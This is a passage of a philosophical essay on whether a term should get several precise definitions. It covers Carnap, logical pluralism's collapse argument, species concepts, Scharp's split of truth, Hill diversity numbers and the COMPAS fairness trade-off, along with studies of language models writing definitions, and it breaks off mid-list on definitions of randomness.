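Reichenbach's own theory seems to need something like Carnap's distinction. A forty-year-old man with tuberculosis belongs to the class of forty-year-old men, the class of tuberculosis patients, and many others. Reichenbach says to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, because that leads to more correct predictions. For example, if there are two equally common types of case, and an event happens in a quarter of one type and three-quarters of the other, it happens in half of all cases. Someone who can tell the types apart will be right three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for someone who can't. The weight of a prediction therefore depends on what a person knows, as Reichenbach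 accepts, whereas the frequency in a given class does not. He would say that the weight is still only a frequency applied to a single case, but Carnap's point about mercury is a good answer to that.

Lehrer (1993), in *Carnap and Reichenbach on Probability with Neurath the Winner*, likewise finds no inconsistency between the two accounts, which he describes as different interpretations of the same mathematics. This defeats Reichenbach's monism about the word "probability" but supports pluralism only modestly, because probability1 and probability2 are two explicanda. Reichenbach also objected that anyone who rejects frequencies has to decide without observation which cases are equally possible. This objection is more relevant to whether one explicandum can have several explicata. Carnap faces the difficulty within probability1, where the "equal cases" measure gives 1/2 for the next thing instead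 of 21/32. He can call the choice between measures practical, but then he has to say what the measure is for.

### Changing the subject

P. F. Strawson's objection applies to explication in general. He said that offering scientific definitions to someone with a philosophical problem is like offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Many philosophical problems come from everyday words, which people use for many purposes. Strawson asks whether an object that feels warm to one man and cold to another therefore has neither property. Replacing "warm" with a temperature reading avoids the puzzle, because people can be mistaken about a temperature. But it doesn't explain what went wrong in the original reasoning. Strawson wanted a philosopher to find the mistake and show why it was tempting.

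According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that many such problems come from the imprecision of ordinary language, and that a problem that disappears when stated more clearly was not a real one. He also denied that there is a sharp line between ordinary and constructed languages, since precise language developed gradually. Justus's answer depends on the philosopher's goal. Philosophers who want to describe what people mean should consult studies of how people use words as well as their own intuitions, but for those who want better concepts for inquiry, closeness to the old meaning is not the main test. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that a precise replacement answers every question people used to ask with the old word.

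Replacing a vague term with several definitions could make the problem of changing the subject worse. If two ecologists replace "balance of nature" with different definitions, each moves away from the original subject and from the other's. If both use the word "stable", a reader can easily equivocate by switching from one definition to the other within a single argument.

But several replacements can also provide the explanation Strawson wanted. Someone with only the concept of high probability could find the faulty step in the argument that a raven confirms Hooke's law, but would not know why that step looked sound. Someone who also had the concept of raised probability could explain why.

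Something similar may work for "warm". We can call an object warm1 if its temperature is above a certain level, and warm2 to a person if touching it warms that person's skin, and define "cold" in the same two ways. Nothing is both warm1 and cold1, but an object can be warm2 to one person and cold2 to another. The puzzle arises if people apply the rule for the first pair of concepts to the second. Definitions can't settle whether people do this, and Strawson was right that somebody has to examine how they use the word.

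### The collapse argument

The most developed argument against keeping several definitions comes from logic. Logical pluralists hold that more than one logic is correct. In the best-known version, due to JC Beall and Greg Restall, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case in which its premises are true. "Case" is vague, and different ways of making it precise produce different logics. If a case is a complete and consistent possible world, we get classical logic, the kind taught in introductory courses. If a case can also be a limited situation, possibly a contradictory one, we get a "relevant" logic, which counts fewer arguments as valid.

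According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Pluralism*, this view is attractive because current usage doesn't seem to single out any one way of making "case" precise. The entry also warns that how plausible a view seems depends on how good people are at thinking of alternatives to it.

The argument "The key is in the drawer or in the coat; it is not in the drawer; so it is in the coat" is valid in classical logic but invalid in relevant logic. Relevant logic allows for contradictory situations, in which the key could be both in the drawer and not in the drawer. Both premises would then be true even if the key were not in the coat.

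Graham Priest, Stephen Read and Rosanna Keefe have all pressed versions of the collapse argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. You know that both premises are true, and you have to decide whether to believe the conclusion.
2. The argument is valid on one account and invalid on the other.
3. The real world is one of the cases that the first account covers, so the conclusion must be true.
4. So you should believe that the key is in the coat, whatever the second account implies.
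5. The same happens whenever the two accounts disagree, so only the first affects what you should believe.

If that is right, the pluralist is really a monist whose one logic is the strongest, the one that counts the most arguments as valid. That logic need not be one the pluralist started with. For example, relevant logic and intuitionistic logic are both weaker rivals of classical logic, and neither proves Peirce's law, ((A → B) → A) → A. But someone who accepts every step that either logic allows can combine those steps to prove it.

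Other critics argue that pluralism collapses in the opposite direction, into the weakest logic. If a valid argument should preserve truth in every kind of case, then an argument is valid only if it counts as valid on every account. The two collapse arguments can't both be right about which logic remains, but either would be a problem for pluralists.

Beall and Restall (2001), in *Defending Logical Pluralism*, answered several of Priest's objections. A pluralist can agree that you should look in the coat but deny that this makes the relevant logic useless, since it still distinguishes arguments that rely on the situation being consistent from arguments that don't. A monist can accept that this distinction is real and still object to calling it a second kind of validity.

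Gillian Russell rejects the assumption that logic tells people what to believe. On her view, logic only describes which arguments preserve truth, so the two accounts of validity never give conflicting advice.

Caret (2018), in *The collapse of logical pluralism has been greatly exaggerated*, defends a different reply, that the meaning of "valid" depends on context, as the meaning of "tall" does. The classical account may apply when someone is looking for a key, and the relevant account when someone is reasoning from a database that contains contradictions. If only one account applies in each context, the two never give competing guidance on the same belief. The drawback is that the accounts may no longer conflict at all, just as a teacher who calls a boy tall for his class doesn't disagree with a coach who calls him short for a basketball player.

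Stei (2017), in *Rivalry, Normativity, and the Collapse of Logical Pluralism*, extends the objection to any view on which at least two logics with different verdicts are correct, the logics are rivals, and logic has authority over what people should believe. Russell avoids the collapse by giving up logic's authority, and Caret's reply seems to avoid it by giving up most of the rivalry, so both defend a milder position than the original. Keefe (2014), in *What logical pluralism cannot be*, suggests that narrower forms of logical pluralism are more plausible, and that philosophers have to assess them case by case.

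### Where the argument carries over

The collapse argument applies, at least in part, to a term outside logic if two definitions classify the same case differently and the classification by itself determines what somebody should do. "Torture" in a criminal statute is an example. If an interrogation method is torture on a broad definition but not on a narrow one, a court can't both convict and acquit someone for using it.

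But only the first half of the argument applies. In the key example, the stronger logic takes priority because the conclusion has to be true. No similar reason favours either the broad or the narrow definition of torture, so the court has to choose based on the law's purpose. The argument shows that the court needs one definition for this case, and perhaps that all courts need the same one for this law, but not that historians or psychologists should use it too.

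The argument doesn't apply to "stable" in ecology. A meadow can have high temporal stability without being Lyapunov stable, and someone who manages it can believe both. She may have to decide which property to preserve, but she can't do so from the definitions alone. The same is true of the two concepts of confirmation.

"Marriage" is a harder case, because a government needs one legal definition while communities attach different meanings to the word. The philosopher A. W. Carus, who takes Carnap's method as a model for politics, proposes that citizens keep the languages of their own communities and negotiate a separate shared one for public decisions. Pearson applies this proposal to debates about marriage and objects that not all citizens accept the pragmatic principles behind it. Someone who thinks marriage has a fixed nature, for example, won't regard its definition as open to negotiation.

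### Species

Biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether "species" needs several definitions. Many biologists define a species as a group of populations that interbreed with one another but not with other groups. Others define it by ancestry, for instance as a distinct branch of the tree of life, and others by the ecological niche its members occupy. These definitions classify some organisms differently, and so give different counts of species. Many dandelions reproduce without sex, so the interbreeding definition doesn't work for them. Some oaks look different and live in different habitats but still exchange genes, so the interbreeding definition may put them in one species when the niche definition would separate them.

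Philip Kitcher argued in 1984 that different ways of grouping organisms into species serve different legitimate interests of biologists, and that all these groupings are real. John Dupré also counts interests from outside biology. For example, a cook has good reason to distinguish garlic from lilies, even though botanists long put them in the same family. Marc Ereshefsky concluded that the word "species" does more harm than good because it suggests that all these groups are of one kind. He proposed replacing it with terms such as "biospecies" for interbreeding groups, "ecospecies" for groups that share a niche, and "phylospecies" for groups defined by ancestry.

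The biologist Kevin de Queiroz thinks that the rival definitions of "species" all treat a species as a lineage of populations that evolves separately from others. When one lineage splits into two, the new lineages may come to look different, stop interbreeding, occupy different niches and form distinct branches on the tree of life. These changes happen at different times and in no fixed order. Biologists who define species by different changes will therefore disagree about lineages that have undergone only some of them. De Queiroz proposes to define a species as a separately evolving lineage, and to treat the other properties as evidence that lineages have separated.

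On this view, the rival definitions describe a single concept, just as a mercury thermometer and a gas thermometer measure the same temperature even if their readings differ slightly.

Evidence about how lineages split would help decide between de Queiroz and the pluralists. If populations that acquire one of the properties usually acquire the rest later, the disagreements are mostly confined to a period of transition, as he suggests. If many groups keep one property and never acquire another, as some oaks seem to, the pluralists have a better case. This would not refute de Queiroz, who requires only separate evolution, but the properties would look less like signs of a single process.

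The new definition also won't settle the dispute if biologists need one of the rival definitions to say what "separately evolving" means. Two populations that exchange a few genes each generation are partly separate. If biologists who study gene flow and biologists who study niches draw the line in different places, they still disagree, now about what counts as separate. Pluralists can add that interbreeding holds some lineages together, while asexual lineages must be held together by something else, so "lineage" may itself cover several kinds of thing.

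Finally, one can ask, as Carnap would, which concepts are more fruitful. If biologists can formulate informative generalisations about all lineages, such as how often they split or die out, the general concept is worth having. If the useful generalisations hold only for interbreeding groups, or only for asexual ones, Ereshefsky's narrower terms would be more fruitful. Even if de Queiroz is right, biologists will need several tests for species, since someone who has only museum skins can't find out which birds would have interbred.

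## Producing the candidate definitions, by hand and with AI systems

There are three main ways to write several definitions of one term. The first is to list the senses in which people already use the term and define each. The second, used when the requirements on the term conflict, is to write a definition for each requirement worth keeping. The third is to write a single formula with an adjustable parameter, so that each setting gives a different definition. Researchers have also tried having AI systems write definitions, though mostly one at a time.

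### Listing the senses in use

The political scientist Giovanni Sartori described a version of the listing method in the 1980s. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as collecting the existing definitions of a term, extracting their characteristics, and organising these in a meaningful way.

The population of Paris is about 2 million if Paris is the area inside the city's legal limits, about 11 million if it is the continuous built-up area, and about 13 million if it includes the towns from which many people commute. Comparing these definitions shows that all three count residents. That suggests a fourth definition, which counts the people who are in the city on a working day and which a transport planner might prefer.

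Such a list depends on what its compiler knows. A computer can help by sorting a large sample of real uses. Haket and Daniels (2024), in *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, did this for 24 words in 1,251 recorded British conversations. They used BERT, an early language model, to turn each occurrence of a word into numbers that reflect the words around it, and then grouped occurrences with similar numbers. They found five groups for "duty", four for "planet" and three for "theory". Of the 24 words, "duty" had the most varied uses.

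These are groups of contexts, and they need not match senses. Four groups for "planet" do not show that astronomers need four definitions, since people could talk about saving the planet and about Jupiter in very different contexts. Two senses that occur in similar sentences could also end up in one group. Everyday conversation contains few technical uses as well. The groups are therefore most useful for checking whether a list has left something out.

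Listing the ways people use a term also finds only the distinctions they already make. A survey of how scientists used "confirms" might well have missed Carnap's distinction between high and raised probability, because people easily confuse the two.

### Splitting "true"

Conflicting requirements also suggest how to split a term, and the two concepts that Kevin Scharp proposed in place of "true" are an example. Scharp, in *Replacing Truth* (2013), argues that truth is an inconsistent concept, because two requirements on it that seem obvious lead to a contradiction:

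- T-In: if snow is white, then "snow is white" is true, and likewise for every other sentence.
- T-Out: if "snow is white" is true, then snow is white, and likewise for every other sentence.

Now let L be the sentence "L is not true".

1. Suppose L is true. By T-Out, things are as L says, so L is not true.
2. The supposition contradicts itself, so L is not true.
3. That is what L says, so by T-In, L is true. This contradicts step 2.

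Scharp keeps both requirements but assigns them to different concepts. Descending truth satisfies T-Out, so if a sentence is descending true, things are as it says. Ascending truth satisfies T-In, so if things are as a sentence says, it is ascending true. A sentence is descending true exactly when its negation is not ascending true.

The argument no longer produces a contradiction. Let M be the sentence "M is not descending true". If M were descending true, then by T-Out M would not be descending true, so M is not descending true. This is M itself, so M is ascending true. But descending truth does not satisfy T-In, so it does not follow that M is descending true.

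The two concepts agree on ordinary sentences such as "snow is white", which Scharp calls safe. In Scharp (2018), *Replies to Bacon, Eklund, and Greenough on Replacing Truth*, he explains that people can legitimately use the old concept of truth in most situations. They need the new concepts only where the difference between them matters, above all in theories of meaning for languages rich enough to contain sentences like L.

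Splitting a concept can leave some of its principles only partly true of each new concept. *Replacing Truth*, Ripley's (2014) review of Scharp's book, gives the example of "and". We expect "p and q" to be true exactly when p is true and q is true. For both descending and ascending truth, if the whole sentence has the property, so does each part, but the converse fails. For example, M and its negation are both ascending true, but the contradiction "M and not M" is not. In place of the converse, Scharp's theory has only a mixed principle, that if both parts are descending true, the whole is ascending true. So after writing a definition for each conflicting requirement, one still has to work out which other requirements each definition meets.

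Some of the results are strange. The instance of T-Out for the liar sentence L is "if L is true, then L is not true". This is logically equivalent to "L is not true", which is L itself. So if logically equivalent sentences always have the same status, a theory that includes T-Out must give one of its own claims the same status as the liar sentence. Scharp avoids this for descending truth by denying that logically equivalent sentences must agree in descending truth. As Ripley points out, a valid argument can then have a descending true premise and a conclusion that is not descending true.

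The new concepts also cannot replace "true" in all its uses. One use is to endorse claims without repeating them, as in "everything in this book is true". But Scharp's book contains the claim that a sentence like M is not descending true, which is the content of M itself. Calling everything in the book descending true would therefore mean disagreeing with it. Calling everything in it ascending true would be too weak, because the negation of M is also ascending true. Scharp answers that no consistent concept can fully do this job and that descending truth comes as close as possible. Ripley agrees that the loss is unavoidable on Scharp's approach.

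Ripley's more basic objection is that Scharp may have split the wrong concept. Some similar paradoxes, such as Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, do not involve truth. Ripley argues that these paradoxes and the truth paradoxes share two principles about valid reasoning, that people can chain arguments together and that they can use a premise more than once. If so, "valid" may be the inconsistent concept. Scharp prefers to blame truth because changing logic would affect arguments that have nothing to do with truth. Ripley replies that some logics restrict chaining and still count every classically valid argument as valid. Conflicting requirements often belong to several concepts, so anyone who uses this method has to decide which concept to split and give a reason.

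### A scale with an adjustable parameter

With other terms, such as "biological diversity", people agree roughly on the meaning but not on how much weight to give one aspect of it. Ecologists agree that a community is more diverse if it has more species and if the species are more evenly represented, but one community can have more species while another has its species more evenly represented.

The ecologist Mark Hill proposed a family of measures for this in 1973. If p₁, p₂, … pₛ are the shares of the S species in a community, the Hill number of order q is

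D(q) = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₛ^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

The parameter q sets how much rare species count. At order 0 every species present contributes 1 to the sum, however rare, so D(0) is the number of species. At order 1 the formula would divide by zero, so ecologists use the value it approaches as q approaches 1, which is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), the exponential of Shannon entropy. At order 2 the formula becomes 1 ÷ (p₁² + … + pₛ²). The sum in brackets is the probability that two individuals picked at random, with replacement, belong to the same species.

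Each result is an "effective number" of species, meaning the number of equally common species that would give the same value. A community of four equally common species therefore has a Hill number of 4 at every order.

By comparison, a community of ten species might have one species that makes up 91 percent of the individuals and nine that make up 1 percent each. At order 2, for example, its sum is 0.91² + 9 × 0.01² = 0.829, and 1 ÷ 0.829 is about 1.2.

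| Order | Ten species, one dominant | Four equal species |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | about 1.65 | 4 |
| 2 | about 1.2 | 4 |

The ranking reverses at an order of about 0.43. Someone who wants to prevent extinctions has reason to use order 0, because all ten species could be lost. Order 2 makes more sense for judging how varied the community will look to a visitor, because nearly every animal they meet will belong to the same species.

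The definitions in this family share useful properties. If two communities of the same size have the same pattern of shares but no species in common, merging them doubles the Hill number at every order. Shannon entropy, which some ecologists use directly as a measure of diversity, instead rises by a fixed amount, ln 2. Also, D(q) never increases as q increases. Somebody who writes definitions one at a time has to discover relations like these separately for each pair.

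A parameter also has drawbacks. It produces infinitely many definitions, most of them almost indistinguishable from their neighbours, so somebody still has to select a few. It also varies only one aspect of the concept. Four equally common species of beetle have a Hill number of 4 at every order q, and so do a beetle, a frog, a fern and a fungus in equal numbers. Anyone who thinks the second group is more diverse needs a definition that considers how different the species are, which no value of q provides. Similarly, no threshold for "high probability" yields a definition in terms of raised probability.

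### Specifying hate-based rhetoric and empathy

Agarwal and colleagues tested how well AI systems turn a broad concept into a precise specification, because people who evaluate AI systems often want to measure something like "fairness" or "creativity" without having defined it. The study covered two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, which is roughly the empathy that people perceive in an AI system's replies.

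In one format, a specification is a set of patterns with slots to fill. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric describes a text that refers to a target group and conveys a hate expression toward it. The target group slot can take values such as religion and race or ethnicity, and the hate expression slot can take values such as slurs, negative stereotypes and dehumanisation. Each value has its own definition.

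They compared three ways of producing a specification:

- One prompt. OpenAI's model o3 received a description of the task, the required format and the criteria for a good specification.
- Several agents. One agent wrote a report on the literature. Others, also running on o3, played a panel of experts who proposed examples and theories over several rounds, while a moderator merged their proposals. Finally, one agent drafted the specification and another criticised it until they had a final version.
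- Published work. The researchers translated an existing academic account of each concept into the same format by hand.

Two experts, one for each concept, each spent about 15 hours scoring the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). They scored the specification on clarity, on whether one could apply it to observable features of a text, and on how fine its distinctions were. They then scored the record of how it was produced, which the one-prompt method does not leave, on whether its decisions and sources were traceable, on completeness, and on relevance to the people who would use it.

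| | Hate-based rhetoric: one prompt | several agents | published | Digital empathy: one prompt | several agents | published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Observable features | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fine distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Traceable decisions | – | 3 | 4 | – | 2 | 5 |
| Completeness | – | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
| Relevance | – | 4 | 2 | – | 4 | 4 |

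Both AI methods did better than the published accounts on observable features and fine distinctions, but the published accounts were not written for this format, so this does not show that they are worse. Overall, the several-agent method produced no better specifications than a single prompt, and it received the lowest possible clarity score for both concepts. Its main advantage is that people can check how it reached its result, but the log of its simulated discussion was over a hundred pages long, and the experts could not examine all of it.

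The experts' main complaint about the AI specifications was inconsistency. One specification defined "target group" by a list of characteristics, then left some of them out of the permitted values and added others. It is hard to tell "gender" from "gender identity" if both definitions mention non-binary people. The definition of "race/ethnicity" was circular, since it referred only to references to groups by race and ethnicity.

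The researchers also measured how much one specification reveals about another, which they call information recoverability. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, labelled 2,000 posts from the social network Gab and 764 replies by AI assistants, once under each specification. A simple statistical model then tried to predict each label in the target specification from the labels in the source specification. For each target label,

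recoverability = 1 − (prediction error ÷ uncertainty).

Both quantities are in bits. The uncertainty is the entropy of the label, which is 1 bit if the label applies to half of the texts. For such a label, if the model's average error (its cross-entropy) is 0.6 bits, recoverability is 0.4. A score of 1 means the label can be predicted perfectly from the source, and 0 means the source helps no more than knowing how often the label applies. The overall score averages over labels, giving more weight to the more uncertain ones.

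For hate-based rhetoric, the scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.505. The several-agent and published specifications predicted the one-prompt specification (0.505 and 0.432) better than it predicted them (0.391 and 0.345), which suggests that the one-prompt specification makes coarser distinctions. For digital empathy, the two AI specifications predicted each other moderately well (0.277 and 0.317), but all scores involving the published account were between 0.124 and 0.172. The published account uses scales for empathy, whereas the AI systems divided it into kinds.

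A low score means that a specification divides the concept differently, not that it is bad. Some of the difference may be noise in the labels. When a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeated the labelling, the two models agreed less about empathy than about hate-based rhetoric. The statistical model is also simple, so it could miss some information that two specifications share.

The evidence about quality is thin. Only two experts judged the specifications, each for a different concept. Both co-authored the study, although they took no part in producing the specifications. They could often tell from a specification's style which method had produced it. The researchers did not test whether the specifications lead to better measurements or save practitioners any work.

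Each system also had to deliver one specification. For hate-based rhetoric, the simulated panel had eleven members, including a human-rights lawyer and a scholar of American free-speech law, whose fields plausibly need different definitions. The moderator merged the panel's proposals into a single list. A system built to produce a family of definitions could have stopped before the merger to determine which disagreements were worth keeping.

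### Counterexample and repair

Philosophers traditionally improve a definition by looking for counterexamples and repairing it. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, tested whether language models can do the same. They chose twenty concepts, ten nouns such as "friend" and "sandwich" and ten verbs such as "to lie" and "to forgive". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each to start with. A friend, for example, was a person you like who also likes you. The procedure then went like this:

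1. One copy of a model describes a case that the definition gets wrong.
2. Another copy revises the definition to handle the case, without changing the subject or merely listing exceptions.
3. The process starts again with the revised definition.

In one set of trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In another, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, worked alone for 10 rounds. The models could see the whole history in half of the runs and only the current definition in the other half, but this made almost no difference.

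Over the 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and the longer definitions tended to become lists of special cases. Their accuracy, which Opus 4.5 rated on a five-point scale, rose modestly in the first two rounds and then stopped improving. By Opus 4.5's own judgment, 48 percent of the counterexamples were valid at the start and only 9 percent at the end.

Bad counterexamples may explain the definitions' extra length, because a model that revises a definition to answer one adds an unnecessary clause. In one case, a model objected to a definition of "neighbour" that required close proximity, on the grounds that a rural family's nearest neighbour might live two miles away. Human judges rejected this counterexample because what counts as close depends on the place. By contrast, a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing was a good counterexample to "a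 game is an activity done for fun".

Opus 4.5 judged counterexamples leniently. The two researchers and three graduate students rated 60 counterexamples from its own runs and accepted 32 percent on average, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60 percent. The five people did not agree closely with one another, and the model agreed with their majority view about as well as they agreed among themselves, so its judgments are not arbitrary. But nobody checked the accuracy ratings of the definitions this way, so the finding that accuracy stopped improving rests on one model's ratings. Drucker and Mahowald also did not have people play the game, so the results don't show that people would do better over as many rounds.

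In the runs on "expert", the requirement that an expert understand the principles of a field, and not just know a lot about it, appeared and disappeared about four times per run. This suggests that some of these definitions were serving two purposes, though the models may simply have been inconsistent. If some good counterexamples supported the requirement and others counted against it, a person using Scharp's method would have written two definitions, one with the requirement and one without. The game doesn't allow that, because each round has to end with one definition.

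### Repetition in open-ended answers

Asking a model the same question many times, or asking many models, produces a family of definitions only if the answers differ in substance. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that they often don't. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each request from each model, focusing on 25 models. To compare two answers, they converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical meanings.

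In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth. Asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river and less often a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the baseline for these figures is too low. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of these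 pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains. Neither team measured how much people repeat one another, and "time is a river" is a very common human metaphor too.

How varied the metaphors were also depends on the definition of variety. Schaeffer and colleagues counted what time was compared to in 750 answers from 15 models. The river appeared in about 80 percent of the answers. They found 37 different comparisons, which is the Hill number of order 0. With the 23 rarest pooled into one group, the Hill number of order 1 was 6.2, and that of order 2 works out at about 3.6. Among answers with only one metaphor, the order 1 number was below 2.

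Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce repetition with min-p sampling, a way of choosing each next word that its inventors designed to give more varied text. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers should also address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the inventors' own data show no gain in variety from min-p, so its failure is little evidence about whether other remedies would work.

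They tried rewording the request instead, such as by telling the model it was a poet known for startling images, or by asking it to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Every rewording made the answers more varied on most of their numerical measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of classifiable answers to about 34 percent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a rise that could easily be chance, and many more answers became impossible to classify.

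*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) found a similar limit with book reviews. It compared reviews by people with reviews by models, some of which were told to write as a particular kind of person. These instructions increased variety, and some models came close to covering the range of points human reviewers made. But the rarer points were still much less common in the models' reviews than in the human ones.

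None of these experiments on variety asked for definitions, and their main measure would not suit definitions. Definitions of Carnap's two concepts of confirmation can differ by a single word, "probable" or "more probable", while Church's and Turing's definitions of "computable function" are equivalent but look nothing alike. To find out whether two definitions really differ, one has to apply them to cases, as Agarwal and colleagues did when they labelled the same texts under different specifications.

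None of the teams asked a model for several rival definitions of one term and scored the set, for instance on how many of the term's reasonable meanings it covered. Such an experiment could use the three methods as instructions. A model could list the requirements on "expert", identify which of them conflict, and then write one definition that requires understanding of principles and another that requires only reliable performance. This may work better than a general request for originality, since the requests for unexpected metaphors had no clear effect on the number of ideas.

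## Stating what each definition gains and gives up

Someone who defines "expert" in two ways, one requiring understanding and the other only reliable performance, still has to explain how the definitions differ. Saying that the first is stricter leaves open how much stricter it is, for which people, and how the author knows. In a trade-off statement, the author states what one definition gains and gives up compared with another, in a form that other people can check. The support can be a proof that nothing satisfies both definitions, a proof that whatever satisfies one also satisfies the other, or a count of the cases on which they disagree.

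### Two definitions of a fair risk score

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk rating, and black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as their white counterparts to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

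Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the records of 6,150 of these defendants and found that both sides had their facts right. They were using different definitions of a fair score:

- Predictive parity: among people with a high-risk rating, the same share reoffends in each group.
- Error rate balance: among people who do not reoffend, the same share has a high-risk rating in each group, and among people who do reoffend, the same share has a low-risk rating.

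To see why these conflict, consider one group of N people and four quantities:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but have a high-risk rating.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but have a low-risk rating.

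In this group, pN people reoffend, and the tool correctly rates (1 − FNR) × pN of them as high risk. The other (1 − p)N people do not reoffend, and the tool wrongly rates FPR × (1 − p)N of them as high risk. The ratio of wrong to correct high-risk ratings is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

FPR × (1 − p)N = (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR) × pN.

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)N gives Chouldechova's relation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

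If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 1,000 people, a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct high-risk ratings | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong high-risk ratings | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

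Enforcing error rate balance instead would make high-risk ratings less reliable in the second group. If the false positive rate were 20 percent in both groups and the false negative rate stayed at 20 percent, the second group would have 160 correct high-risk ratings and 160 wrong ones. A high-risk rating would then be right 80 percent of the time in the first group and 50 percent in the second.

In the Broward County data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Under the relation, if PPV and FNR were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended. ProPublica counted scores above 4 as high risk. Some critics preferred a cut-off of 7, but Chouldechova found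 a substantial gap there too.

She also worked out how the gap affects people if a high-risk rating brings a longer sentence. Suppose people rated high risk get 12 months and everyone else gets 2 (again invented numbers). In the table above, people who would not have reoffended then serve 4 months on average in the first group and 2.5 in the second. The difference is always the extra sentence multiplied by the gap in false positive rates, here 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 months.

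Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a high or low rating. They considered three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second requires that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups. The third requires that people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups.

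The core of the argument is short. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of people who do not, the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

If y is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates are equal. If y is 1, then x is 0, so the tool predicts perfectly.

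The three conditions are therefore compatible only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. If the base rates are equal, a tool can satisfy all three by giving everyone the same score, but that wouldn't distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only if one of these two special cases holds approximately.

Chouldechova's two definitions are compatible in one further case. If a tool never wrongly rates anyone as high risk, PPV is 1 and FPR is 0 in both groups, even if it misses a fifth of the people who reoffend in each group. This doesn't contradict the other theorem, because calibration also applies to people rated low risk. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, one in six people rated low risk would reoffend in the first group, but only one in 21 in the second.

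The theorems apply to human judges as well as software because they don't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores. But they don't show which definition to prefer, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. The theorems also apply to outcomes as recorded. Recidivism here usually means a new arrest, so if police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a trade-off statement based on these figures describes arrests rather than crimes.

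### Four definitions of a random sequence

Some definitions, such as those of a random sequence, do not conflict, because whatever satisfies one also satisfies the other. If you toss a fair coin forever and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, any particular infinite sequence has probability zero, so improbability alone can't distinguish the random ones.

In 1966 the mathematician Per Martin-Löf defined a sequence as random if it passes every statistical test of a certain kind. In each test, a program lists a set of sequences for each number n, with total probability at most 1/2ⁿ, and a sequence fails if it belongs to all of these sets. For example, let the nth set contain the sequences with a 0 in each of the first n even-numbered places. A sequence with a 0 in every even-numbered place belongs to every set, so it is not random. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance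 versus Randomness* explains, a sequence fails if a statistician would reject it at every level of significance, however strict.

It is easier to compare Martin-Löf's definition with its rivals in terms of betting. A gambler starts with some money and bets at fair odds on each digit in turn. A strategy wins if the gambler's money grows without limit. The four best-known definitions rule out different kinds of winning strategy:

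- A sequence is Martin-Löf random if no strategy wins against it, even among strategies for which a program can only produce better and better lower estimates of the gambler's money, without ever knowing how close they are.
- It is computably random if no strategy that a program can calculate exactly wins against it.
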